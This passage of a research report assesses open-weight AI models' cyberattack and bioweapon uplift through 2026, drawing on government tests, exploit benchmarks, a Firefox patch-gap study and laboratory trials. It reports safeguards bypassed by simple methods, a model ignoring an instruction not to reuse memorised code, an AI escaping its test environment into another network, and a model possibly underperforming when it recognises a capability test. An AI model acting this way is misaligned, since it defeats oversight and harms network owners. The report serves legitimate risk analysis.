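Even if more developers publish results, the results will be hard to compare. Casper and colleagues report that these tests have no standard procedure and that the outcome can depend on the training settings and on which kinds of modification the testers try. A company could call a brief attempt to remove refusals a worst-case test and get a reassuring result. Careful testing also delays a release while competitors publish. Thinking Machines Lab dealt with this in November 2026 by offering its next model, Inkling 2 Small, through its own service first. The company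 said in *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) that it intended to publish the weights a week later, once outside safety testing was complete.

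## How capable are open-weight models at cyberattack, and what harm has followed?

In August 2025 OpenAI's gpt-oss could not get through any of five simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot was about to publish, completed a different simulated network without help. Tests leave little doubt that open-weight models have become much better at hacking. How attackers have used them is less clear. There are reports of attacks in which AI did most of the work, but by early December 2026 no public report appears to have traced a serious attack to a named open-weight model.

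### The capability lag

The capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. In July 2026, AISI estimated the lag for hacking using two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It looked for closed models with results similar to each and counted the months between the release dates.

One set of results came from 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, such as finding a flaw in a program. Eighteen suit a person with a technical background and little knowledge of security, and eight normally require more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the strongest closed models of February at every level of difficulty, though the comparison is least certain at the hardest level because it had only eight tasks. DeepSeek V4-Pro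 did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Both models were further behind on AISI's simulated company network. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far as Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the leading models for hacking even when it came out, so DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the leading models on this test. AISI's overall estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than DeepSeek V4-Pro. Even so, the lag has probably shrunk, since AISI's estimate for models released between January and September 2025 was 6 to 10 months.

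The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2 separately and got a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as about equal to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older. The best closed models were well ahead of both. GLM-5.2 solved 39% of a set of difficult hacking exercises, compared with 66% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and just over 70% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

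In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published a longer estimate of the lag between open-weight and closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry scored models on an index of hacking ability and found that GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had announced in August, performed as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier.

This doesn't show that the lag grew over the summer. AISI and Epoch used different tests, and AISI's own estimates of GLM-5.2's lag differ by almost three months between the short tasks and the network. Closed models also improve in jumps, and some of the largest AISI has measured came in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open-weight model that scores slightly below one of those two is matched with an older and much weaker model, so a small difference in score can add a couple of months to the lag.

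The measured lag also depends on the date of measurement. AISI counted from one release to another. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe Epoch's figure as a comparison between today's best open-weight model and the closed models of 6 to 7 months ago, and by then GLM-5.3 had been public for several weeks. Suppose that every new open-weight model matches a closed model four months older on the day it comes out, and that a new one arrives every three months. The lag would be four months on release day and nearly seven just before the next release, even though the pace of development hadn't changed.

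Open-weight models may also lag further behind in hacking than in other abilities. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, they have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, a gap in score similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag in hacking might be longer because the April jumps were larger in that field than elsewhere, though the two indexes don't use the same tests.

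AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without the safeguards. Anthropic gave selected defenders early access to Mythos Preview in April, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone writes a fix and users install it, and five months is not long for a hospital or a factory with old equipment to install fixes.

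### Kimi K3 and a complete attack

In July 2026, two government bodies, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI, jointly tested Kimi K3 on the 32-step network from AISI's earlier evaluations. K3 reached step 17 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts. The other nine must have averaged only about 15 steps, so the model usually stalled around halfway. The one success suggests that K3 failed more often because it lost its way than because it lacked an essential skill. An attacker could therefore improve the odds by running more copies. If each attempt had an independent one in ten chance, 20 attempts would give about an 88% chance of at least one success. However, one success in ten attempts is weak evidence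 of the true rate. The best closed models completed all 32 steps in six or seven of their ten attempts.

K3 was much weaker at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of flaws in other software. The most serious exploits let an attacker run any code on the target. K3 built none of these in 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself, provided that someone directs it and gives it a way in. The attack also needs a route through the network. The designers of the simulated network built one in, but a real company's network may not have one. K3's safeguards did nothing to prevent the attempts.

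### What Z.ai said about GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks because it considered the model so capable at finding and exploiting flaws. In the title of its announcement, Z.ai called these abilities "emergent", a word researchers usually keep for abilities nobody trained a model to have. But Axios reports that Z.ai trained the model specifically to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, so general improvement in long tasks may have helped but was not the only cause.

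GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test that uses known security flaws, and beat some leading American models. Z.ai also said the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 real software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old. The model did worse than Western models on other security tests, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026).

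The count of 2,436 flaws should be treated with caution, because an automated search can produce many apparent problems, and people still have to work out which ones matter. In the research paper behind CyberGym, 759 crashes yielded only 9 confirmed flaws that nobody had known about. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) notes that only 53 of the 2,436 flaws had been disclosed by 18 August. That isn't in itself a sign of exaggeration, because only four days had passed and researchers normally keep a flaw secret until somebody has repaired it.

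Z.ai described the model as better at finding flaws than at exploiting them deeply, according to KrASIA. But the scores of the company's models on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 24.4% for GLM-5.2 to 54.4% for GLM-5.3 in about two months.

### What outsiders found

Japan's AI Safety Institute, part of a government information technology agency, checked that rise using ExploitBench's 41 known flaws in V8. V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. The test software runs whatever the model submits and awards up to 16 points for what the submission achieves, so merely describing an attack earns no points.

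In the first attempt, GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points, less than the older GLM-5.2, and submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute corrected the settings of the software connecting the model to the test and ran both models again. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 points and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. GLM-5.3 reached the most serious level in eight tasks, compared with one for Opus 4.8 and none for GLM-5.2. The 41 tasks cost about $679 in total.

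A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that the model was nearly harmless. The institute rightly concluded that failure under one set of conditions doesn't prove that an open-weight model lacks an ability, since attackers can change the conditions repeatedly. Its view of the field also changed within a month. On 2 October it said, based on tests of GLM-5.2, that the spread of advanced exploit-building to open-weight models was limited. It published the GLM-5.3 results on 30 October.

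CAISI had already assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September and found it to be the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The table gives ExploitBench scores as a percentage of the points available.

| Model | Japan's AI Safety Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 21% | 21%, or 24% in the joint test with the UK |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | No score | 32% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 52% | About 61%, best of three tries |
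| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 33% | 38% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | No score | 41% |
| Claude Mythos Preview (closed) | No score | 57% |

CAISI's score for GLM-5.3 looks higher than its score for Mythos Preview, but CAISI may not have calculated the two the same way. It also tested the closed models with their outer safeguards switched off, so the scores measure ability rather than what an ordinary customer could get the models to do. The improvement from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is better supported, because Z.ai, CAISI and the Japanese institute all found it. On this test, the open-weight GLM went from clearly behind Opus 4.8 to clearly ahead of it in one release.

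Anthropic reached a similar conclusion and gave a stronger warning. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*), a difference that could easily be chance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so on this measure GLM-5.3 lagged it by a little over four months, less than Epoch's estimate.

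Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same methods failed against Anthropic's own protected models. They conclude that the weak safeguards give malicious people significantly more hacking ability, though they acknowledge that defenders benefit from the model too.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers and governments come to see a free rival as dangerous. That is a reason for caution about its findings, particularly the comparison of safeguards, in which Anthropic chose both the attacks and the models. The finding about ability has independent support, because the Japanese institute had no such interest and ranked GLM-5.3 above one of Anthropic's own models. The finding about safeguards is consistent with other tests. CAISI found in July that GLM-5.2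 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused to build an exploit when the work was presented as a technical task.

The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on longer attacks, using 13 scenarios that drew on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from mistakes. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model refused none of the scenarios and completed three at least once. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better. GLM-5.3 did not complete the other ten, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that it trails the leading models.

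### Remembered answers

In another test, Irregular had GLM-5.3 look for flaws that researchers had planted in well-known open-source programs. It found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80% of the successful runs, since the model could compare the altered program with the original. Irregular then told the model not to reproduce remembered code, but it repeatedly did so anyway. Closed models have shown the same reliance on memory.

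This weakens any claim that a high score means a model can discover new flaws. The same doubt applies to ExploitBench, since all 41 flaws were public and GLM-5.3's training data may have included descriptions of them. The Japanese institute says it cannot tell from its results whether the model relied on memorized material or new reasoning. The institute also tested V8 alone, without the barriers that a complete browser puts around it, so a top score does not mean that the model could take over someone's computer.

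A model that has memorised a known flaw, rather than found it independently, may still be useful against an organisation that hasn't fixed it. Attackers often use flaws that have been public for months, because many organisations are slow to install security updates.

### Six Firefox releases

Epoch AI's patch-gap study comes closer to real conditions because it used complete browsers and recent flaws. The patch gap is the time between when a security fix becomes public and when it reaches users' machines. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use Mozilla's published Firefox fixes to build exploits before the browser's roughly 200 million users received those fixes.

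GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six Firefox releases that came out between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, a person could have lost private files just by visiting a prepared web page. The researchers used only information available on the day of each release and attacked only their own test copies. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12 hours. No safeguard at Z.ai or any other company that served the model interrupted the work.

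Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but Epoch spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox research, including building a realistic test environment. Spread over six releases, that is at least $17,000 each. The first person to attempt such an attack would have to pay for experiments and failures, while someone who obtained the finished set-up could repeat it for about $1,000. Epoch set out to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. Few such people could have done the preparation, though they might buy the finished set-up from someone who had.

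The attacks on the most recent releases also needed a second, unpublished flaw, so reading the public fixes was not enough. The same approach failed against Chrome, although Epoch spent about $100,000 on that too. Ament and colleagues don't regard the failure as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger model might have changed the result. It does show that an approach that works against one well-maintained browser may not work against another.

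A stronger model than GLM-5.3 may already exist. When Epoch published the study on 30 October, Moonshot was due to release the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and its own early results suggested that the model might be better at this work. No outside assessment of K3.1 Pro seems to have appeared by early December. GLM-5.3's first score of 0.61 in Japan is a reason not to read much into either a developer's claims or a disappointing early test.

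### Attacks that people have observed

Attacks run largely by AI now happen outside the laboratory. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, an American consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, lists several. In autumn 2025 Anthropic reported a large spying campaign that AI had carried out almost entirely by itself. In July 2026 an AI model escaped from its test environment and broke into another organisation's working network. By mid-August suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used largely autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country. Booz Allen does not link any of these attacks to an open-weight model.

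The closest public evidence of criminal use concerns stolen computing power. According to 日本時事新聞, the Japanese institute refers to reports that attackers have run open-weight models on hijacked cloud systems. Such hijacking weakens two of the limits on attackers who use large models, because somebody else pays for the hardware and the cloud provider's records lead to the hijacking victim. The reports do not establish how much the models contributed to any later attack.

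Known cases will lean towards closed models even if attackers use open-weight models just as often, so this record doesn't show that attackers prefer closed models. Anthropic could describe the 2025 campaign because it had a record of the attackers' requests. When attackers run a model privately, its developer has no such record, and the victim's investigators usually find the damage without finding out what wrote the code. Nobody can say how strong this bias is.

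When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security specialists were concerned the model would make advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* goes further, arguing that privately run models at this level could change how the criminal economy works.

Saxe argues that open-weight models could add to cybercrime without a spectacular attack. Online criminals tend to specialize, with some selling access to hacked networks, others moving money and others selling tools. Most of these businesses aren't held back by a single difficult task, so a model that only broke into computers would change less than people expect. A private assistant that helped with many tasks could make each criminal more productive, and one person might supervise several intrusions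 at once. This is plausible but still a forecast. Evidence for it would be more victims and smaller, faster crimes, which are easy to mistake for ordinary growth in crime.

GLM-5.3 is also small enough to be practical for such groups. It has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so it can fit in the memory of about ten top gaming graphics cards. Most individuals couldn't afford that many, but a profitable gang easily could.

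### October 2026

In October 2026 software makers disclosed an unusual number of critical flaws in widely used programs, and some people began calling the month "Black October". One of the worst was PHP2Shell, a flaw in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. Another was in GitLab, which many companies use to store and manage code. At the end of the month the cryptocurrency exchange Binance stopped withdrawals after a suspected theft of billions of dollars.

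AI clearly played a part in at least some of this. *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that security researchers found the PHP flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. They were defenders and reported what they found. *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (SC Media UK, 2026) said that by 26 October attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported large-scale exploitation.

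The role of open-weight models is unknown. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for about two months, so attackers and defenders could both have been using it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it contributed to the rise in disclosures. Closed models had also improved, and far more people were searching for flaws. A rise in disclosures mainly reflects more searching. If defenders find and repair 500 flaws before criminals find them, disclosures rise by 500 even though the danger has fallen.

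Open-weight models could still make a wave like this more dangerous. Every published fix reveals a flaw in the unrepaired version, and in the Firefox study GLM-5.3 could sometimes use that information within a day or two. Defenders using closed models may therefore be producing fixes that attackers with open-weight models can work from. If so, attacks might increase even when defenders find many flaws. There is no public information on whether this happened in October. Software makers can reduce the risk by getting updates to users faster.

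### Lambert's argument and his second thoughts

On 6 October, before most of these disclosures, Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, argued that the warnings about open-weight models had been exaggerated. He wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview seem so alarming in April, but that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release there was little public sign that much had changed. He said the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected more security incidents, but more as an acceleration of existing trouble than as a new kind of disaster. In his view, the people giving the warnings had made a testable prediction that was on course to be proved wrong.

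The argument usefully specifies a date and a model, which this debate usually lacks. If any criminal could have used GLM-5.3 to shut down hospitals and banks at once, somebody would probably have done it by October. The absence of such an attack is evidence against the most extreme forecasts.

It is much weaker evidence against a moderate increase in crime. Intrusions often stay hidden for weeks, and companies take time to disclose them. Even complete figures would have been hard to interpret so soon. Suppose 30 serious intrusions normally become public each month, and open-weight models raised the number to 36. Monthly counts of that size vary by five or six by chance, so one month of data could not reliably reveal the change. Over a year the total would rise from 360 to 432, which would be hard to attribute to chance, though investigators would still have to rule out closed models and other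 causes.

Some critics said Lambert was attacking a claim that the AI safety community had never made. He replied with examples in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), published on 30 October. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic had written that the consequences of such abilities spreading "could be severe". Lambert considered Zvi Mowshowitz's prediction of chaos more reasonable. Lambert's examples show that some prominent people used strong language, but not that Wiblin or Anthropic expected the damage within six weeks. A quiet September also does little to refute Anthropic's statement, which only described a possibility.

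Lambert largely stood by his earlier article but said that he was nervous about it and was not a security expert. He most regretted the word "fine". He now expects an expensive period in which the whole software industry has to change how it works, and thinks people who had not prepared for that would find the word too mild. He also gave more credit to those who had warned of a new period of instability. He observed that the trouble had so far mostly affected organisations that run large digital products, but accepted that this could change.

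He still thinks that people overestimate what a single exploit achieves. In the Firefox case, an attacker would also have to get victims to visit the prepared page and then find a way to profit from the files. He is right, and this is a good reason not to count every successful test as a future attack. But his point is weaker than it was a year ago, because Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 have both occasionally completed long attacks in simulations, which means that models can sometimes carry out the steps around the exploit too.

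More broadly, Lambert thinks that open-weight models help keep attack and defence in balance, because defenders can use them too. Ament and colleagues make no claim about that balance, but their study includes a small example that supports his view. They told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw that the most recent attacks had needed, and Mozilla fixed it in the Firefox release of 27 October. A criminal who had found the same flaw with the same model would not have reported it.

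## How much could open-weight models help someone make a biological weapon?

By late 2026, open-weight models scored well above human experts on written tests about laboratory work with dangerous viruses. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with help from AI models completed the main tasks no more often than novices with only the internet. That trial used closed models from mid-2025, and no public laboratory trial appears to have tested an open-weight model. How much these models would help an attacker depends on how well test scores predict their usefulness in physical laboratory work, and on how much the attacker already knows.

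### Language models and biological design tools

A general language model such as GLM-5.2 can explain a technique, summarise research papers and suggest why an experiment went wrong. Anyone who can type a question can use one. Novices have the most to learn from such a model but are the least likely to notice a wrong answer.

A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts or proposes new ones. Researchers use these tools for tasks such as looking for new medicines. The tools produce candidate designs rather than advice, and Bengio and colleagues note that the designs often fail to work as intended. Someone has to choose a sensible goal, decide which candidates are worth making, then make and test them, so the tools mainly help people who already have training and a laboratory.

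However, those people could gain a lot. A language model mostly helps with what somebody has already discovered, but a design tool might propose something that doesn't exist in nature. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment that used such a tool to generate a heavily modified virus from scratch. The virus infects bacteria, not people, but nobody had previously used AI to design a whole genome.

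Language models are also making design tools easier to operate. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that running these tools generally takes computational experts days or weeks, and that general models can now help non-experts do it. Anthropic sells one of those models, but GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* makes the same point about misuse, arguing that AI agents open design tools to novices and let experts generate and test far more designs. The novice still has only a digital design, and Anthropic says that checking designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

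### Data that developers leave out

Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. In another study they cite, 23% of the highest-performing tools had high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the highest-performing tools was both.

Refusals are hard to apply to these tools. A request to a language model often reveals something about the user's purpose, but a user may give a design tool only a sequence, and a vaccine researcher and an attacker might enter the same one. Some developers have therefore removed data on dangerous viruses before training, so that the tool doesn't learn to make good predictions about them. This also makes the tool less useful for research on vaccines and treatments for those viruses.

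Fine-tuning an open-weight biological design tool can restore some of the capability it lost when its developers left data out of its training, and GovAI expects AI agents to make this easier. Excluding the data still helps somewhat, because restoring the capability takes suitable data, computing power and enough knowledge to judge the result. These requirements stop most novices but are a much weaker obstacle to trained biologists, who are also best able to use the tool.

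### What written tests measure

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) contains the most recent broad comparison of open-weight language models. The American company published it in November with its first open-weight model, Beam. Reflection tested 13 open-weight models on four sets of questions written by specialists. The table compares the best scores with the reference scores for human experts.

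| Subject of the test | Experts | Best open-weight model | Beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 33% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) | 48.5% |
| Advanced research problems | 14% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) | 37.9% |
| Practical virology, text only | 21.1% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) | 52% |
| Laboratory work with human pathogens | 31% | 61% (Beam) | 61% |

All 13 models scored higher than the experts on the questions about human pathogens. The lowest score among them was 48.3%. One of the models, gpt-oss-120b, was more than a year old.

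The experts' scores look low partly because the marking was strict. Except in the test of research problems, each question listed between four and ten statements, and an answer counted only if it picked out every true statement and no false ones. An expert who judged nine out of ten statements correctly scored nothing for that question. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), which used several of the same tests, reports that experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could look things up but could not ask a colleague or an AI model. A score of 31% therefore doesn't mean these experts get most of their laboratory work wrong.

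The models were marked in the same way, so they really were better at answering these questions. But specialists wrote the questions in technical language and included the relevant details. A novice with a failed experiment may not know which details matter, and testing the model alone can't show whether that person would ask a useful question or follow the answer correctly.

### How often models refuse

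Whether a model will answer at all is a separate issue. In July 2026, CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Well-known tricks for getting around refusals often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. CAISI measured how fully the models complied, not whether their answers were correct, so a long, mistaken answer would have counted against a model as much as an accurate one.

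The American models were closed and ran with their developers' outer filters on, while CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The comparison fairly reflects what an ordinary user of each model would encounter, but it doesn't show that Z.ai's refusal training was worse, because the filters may account for part of the difference.

Reflection's results suggest that weak refusals are common among open-weight models wherever they come from. Reflection tested 13 models on 398 high-risk biology requests that a model should decline. Meta's Muse Glimmer refused 77% of them, Beam 65% and gpt-oss-120b 61%. None of the other ten, which included American models such as Inkling, refused more than 36%. All 13 answered at least 97% of a separate set of harmless questions, so stronger refusals did little to reduce ordinary usefulness. These figures apply only to the published versions, not to modified copies.

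### Trials in which novices solve problems or write plans

Controlled trials measure more directly how much AI models help people. Zhang and colleagues gave 57 novices biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use closed models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, while the others had only the internet. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, not their accuracy. The novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken.

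This is strong evidence that models help untrained people with biological questions, though only ten of the 57 worked on the written tests. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices weren't getting all the help available. On one design problem, everyone received a published paper containing much of what they needed, and the group with AI did no better than the group without it, so much of the benefit may lie in finding the right information. However, Zhang and colleagues made a mistake in the instructions for that problem, so that result is weak evidence.

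Answering questions correctly is still far from being able to carry out an attack. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 non-experts to write plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The 139 people given the biological scenario were told to imagine a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. Some used an unreleased model, some used only the internet, and some started with the internet and revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing who had used AI.

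The model gave no material uplift in biology. The same method did detect uplift for radiological weapons, so it could find an effect. But an improvement counted only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people planned from scratch and when they revised. The result therefore does not rule out a smaller benefit, or one that appeared in only one of those situations. Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings are informed guesses about what would have happened.

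Reflection ran a smaller planning trial with open-weight models. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a laboratory plan, ten with an early version of Beam and ten with Kimi K3. An expert marked the plans against 14 requirements. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

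Reflection concludes that neither model offers material uplift to novices, but the trial can't support that conclusion because it had no group without AI. It measured the difference between the two models, not how much either helps beyond what is on the internet. The median score of zero also doesn't rule out danger, because most people who want to make a biological weapon would presumably fail with any amount of help, and the danger comes from the few who might not. One high score in ten could be luck, or it could mean that a capable minority gets much further than everyone else, and a trial of 20 people is too small to show which.

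### The largest laboratory trial

Researchers test volunteers on harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed to make a weapon, because they can't ask volunteers to make one, and treaties and national laws restrict even close imitations. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that did this with Los Alamos National Laboratory staff who had no practical laboratory experience. Pilots like this have had very few participants.

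Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Each person had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work on five tasks without human guidance. Three of the tasks formed a core sequence that stood in for the main work of producing a virus. The AI group used the leading closed models of summer 2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

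Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is far too small to suggest that AI made people worse. The result is also weak evidence that AI had no effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

Other results suggest some benefit. The AI group reached 21 of the 22 stages tracked within the tasks at a higher rate than the internet group. On one of the more basic tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight hindrance to a substantial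 help.

Small advantages at each step could compound into a large one. If a project had five independent steps and AI made success at each one 1.4 times as likely, overall success would be more than five times as likely. The trial showed no sign of this compounding. AI made completing all three core tasks an estimated 1.3 times as likely, about the same increase as for a single task, although that estimate is just as uncertain.

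The work was easier than a real project in some ways, because the laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, some tasks were simplified, and nobody had to join the tasks into one continuous process. It was harder in other ways, because participants could not ask a person for help, study at home or continue after eight weeks. A determined group would not accept these limits.

### Did the models fail, or the hands?

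The usual explanation for a result like this is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. This fits the explanation, since a video can show what a technique looks like.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), by researchers from SecureBio and the policy institute RAND, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models also frequently gave wrong advice. It reports that 2026 models give more accurate advice on the same problems. A better model would help novices only a little if they failed because they lacked hands-on skill. But if they failed partly because the model told them to use the wrong materials, then newer models have already removed some of the barrier, and Hong's result understates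 what a novice could do today.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The three writers and their colleagues at SecureBio have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them. Hong's trial partly supports their argument. More than half of the novices who had only the internet managed a task that the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But only about one in 17 participants completed the whole core sequence, even though everything they needed was already in the room. Combining basic skills without a mistake may be hard even when each skill is easy to learn.

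Newer closed models seem to help more with planning. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's safety tests of Mythos Preview, reports that people using the model to write a virology protocol made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and in a second trial the assessors judged that no plan was both greatly improved by AI help and likely to succeed.

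Oddly, Opus 4.6 did worse than the model it replaced. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) suggests that a model may underperform when it recognises that it is being tested for dangerous abilities, so the result could reflect how Opus 4.6 behaved in the test rather than what it can do. The same paper calls the evidence on biological uplift ambiguous, with large differences between stages of the work.

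### What experts expect

Before the results of Hong's trial were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to predict them. They expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. Both figures were much too high, so the forecasters clearly underestimated how hard the work would be. It is less clear that they overestimated how much the models would help, because they expected AI to make success 2.25 times as likely, which is just inside the range that the data allow.

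According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the forecasters also said that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, they would associate that result with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. They evidently thought that laboratory skill was only one of the barriers. These forecasters had just been wrong about a simpler question, but no better estimate seems to be available.

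Experts also disagree about who would benefit. Most trials study novices, who have the most to learn. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) predicts that organised groups will benefit more from a model than lone novices, because groups can pool skills and equipment. It adds that a small improvement to a state's advanced programme could matter more than a large improvement to a beginner's. Insiders are a separate worry, since someone who already works in a laboratory may be able to get round its checks.

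The limited evidence about real users points towards trained people. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that all five worrying cases of biological research that Anthropic disclosed in September involved scientists. This is weak evidence about attackers in general, because scientists probably ask more biology questions than anyone else and not every worrying project is an attempt to make a weapon.

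In October 2026 Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5, warned that AI could change the threat from biological weapons. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) also reports that AISI found models getting better at biology questions but still struggling to complete a design task from start to finish.

The best closed models are more capable. Forkast reports that, in Anthropic's assessment, Claude Fable 5 could significantly help a malicious person. Anthropic therefore switches some biology questions to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that an August revision cut these switches by about 85%, mostly to avoid interrupting harmless questions. An open-weight model as capable as Fable 5 would lack this protection on a private machine. It is unclear when one will appear, because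 open-weight models may trail closed ones by a different amount in biology than in hacking or general ability.

### Past attacks

Even with good advice, an attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, produce enough of a dangerous agent, keep it usable and spread it, without becoming infected or attracting the police. Failure at any step stops the attack and, judging by history, is common.

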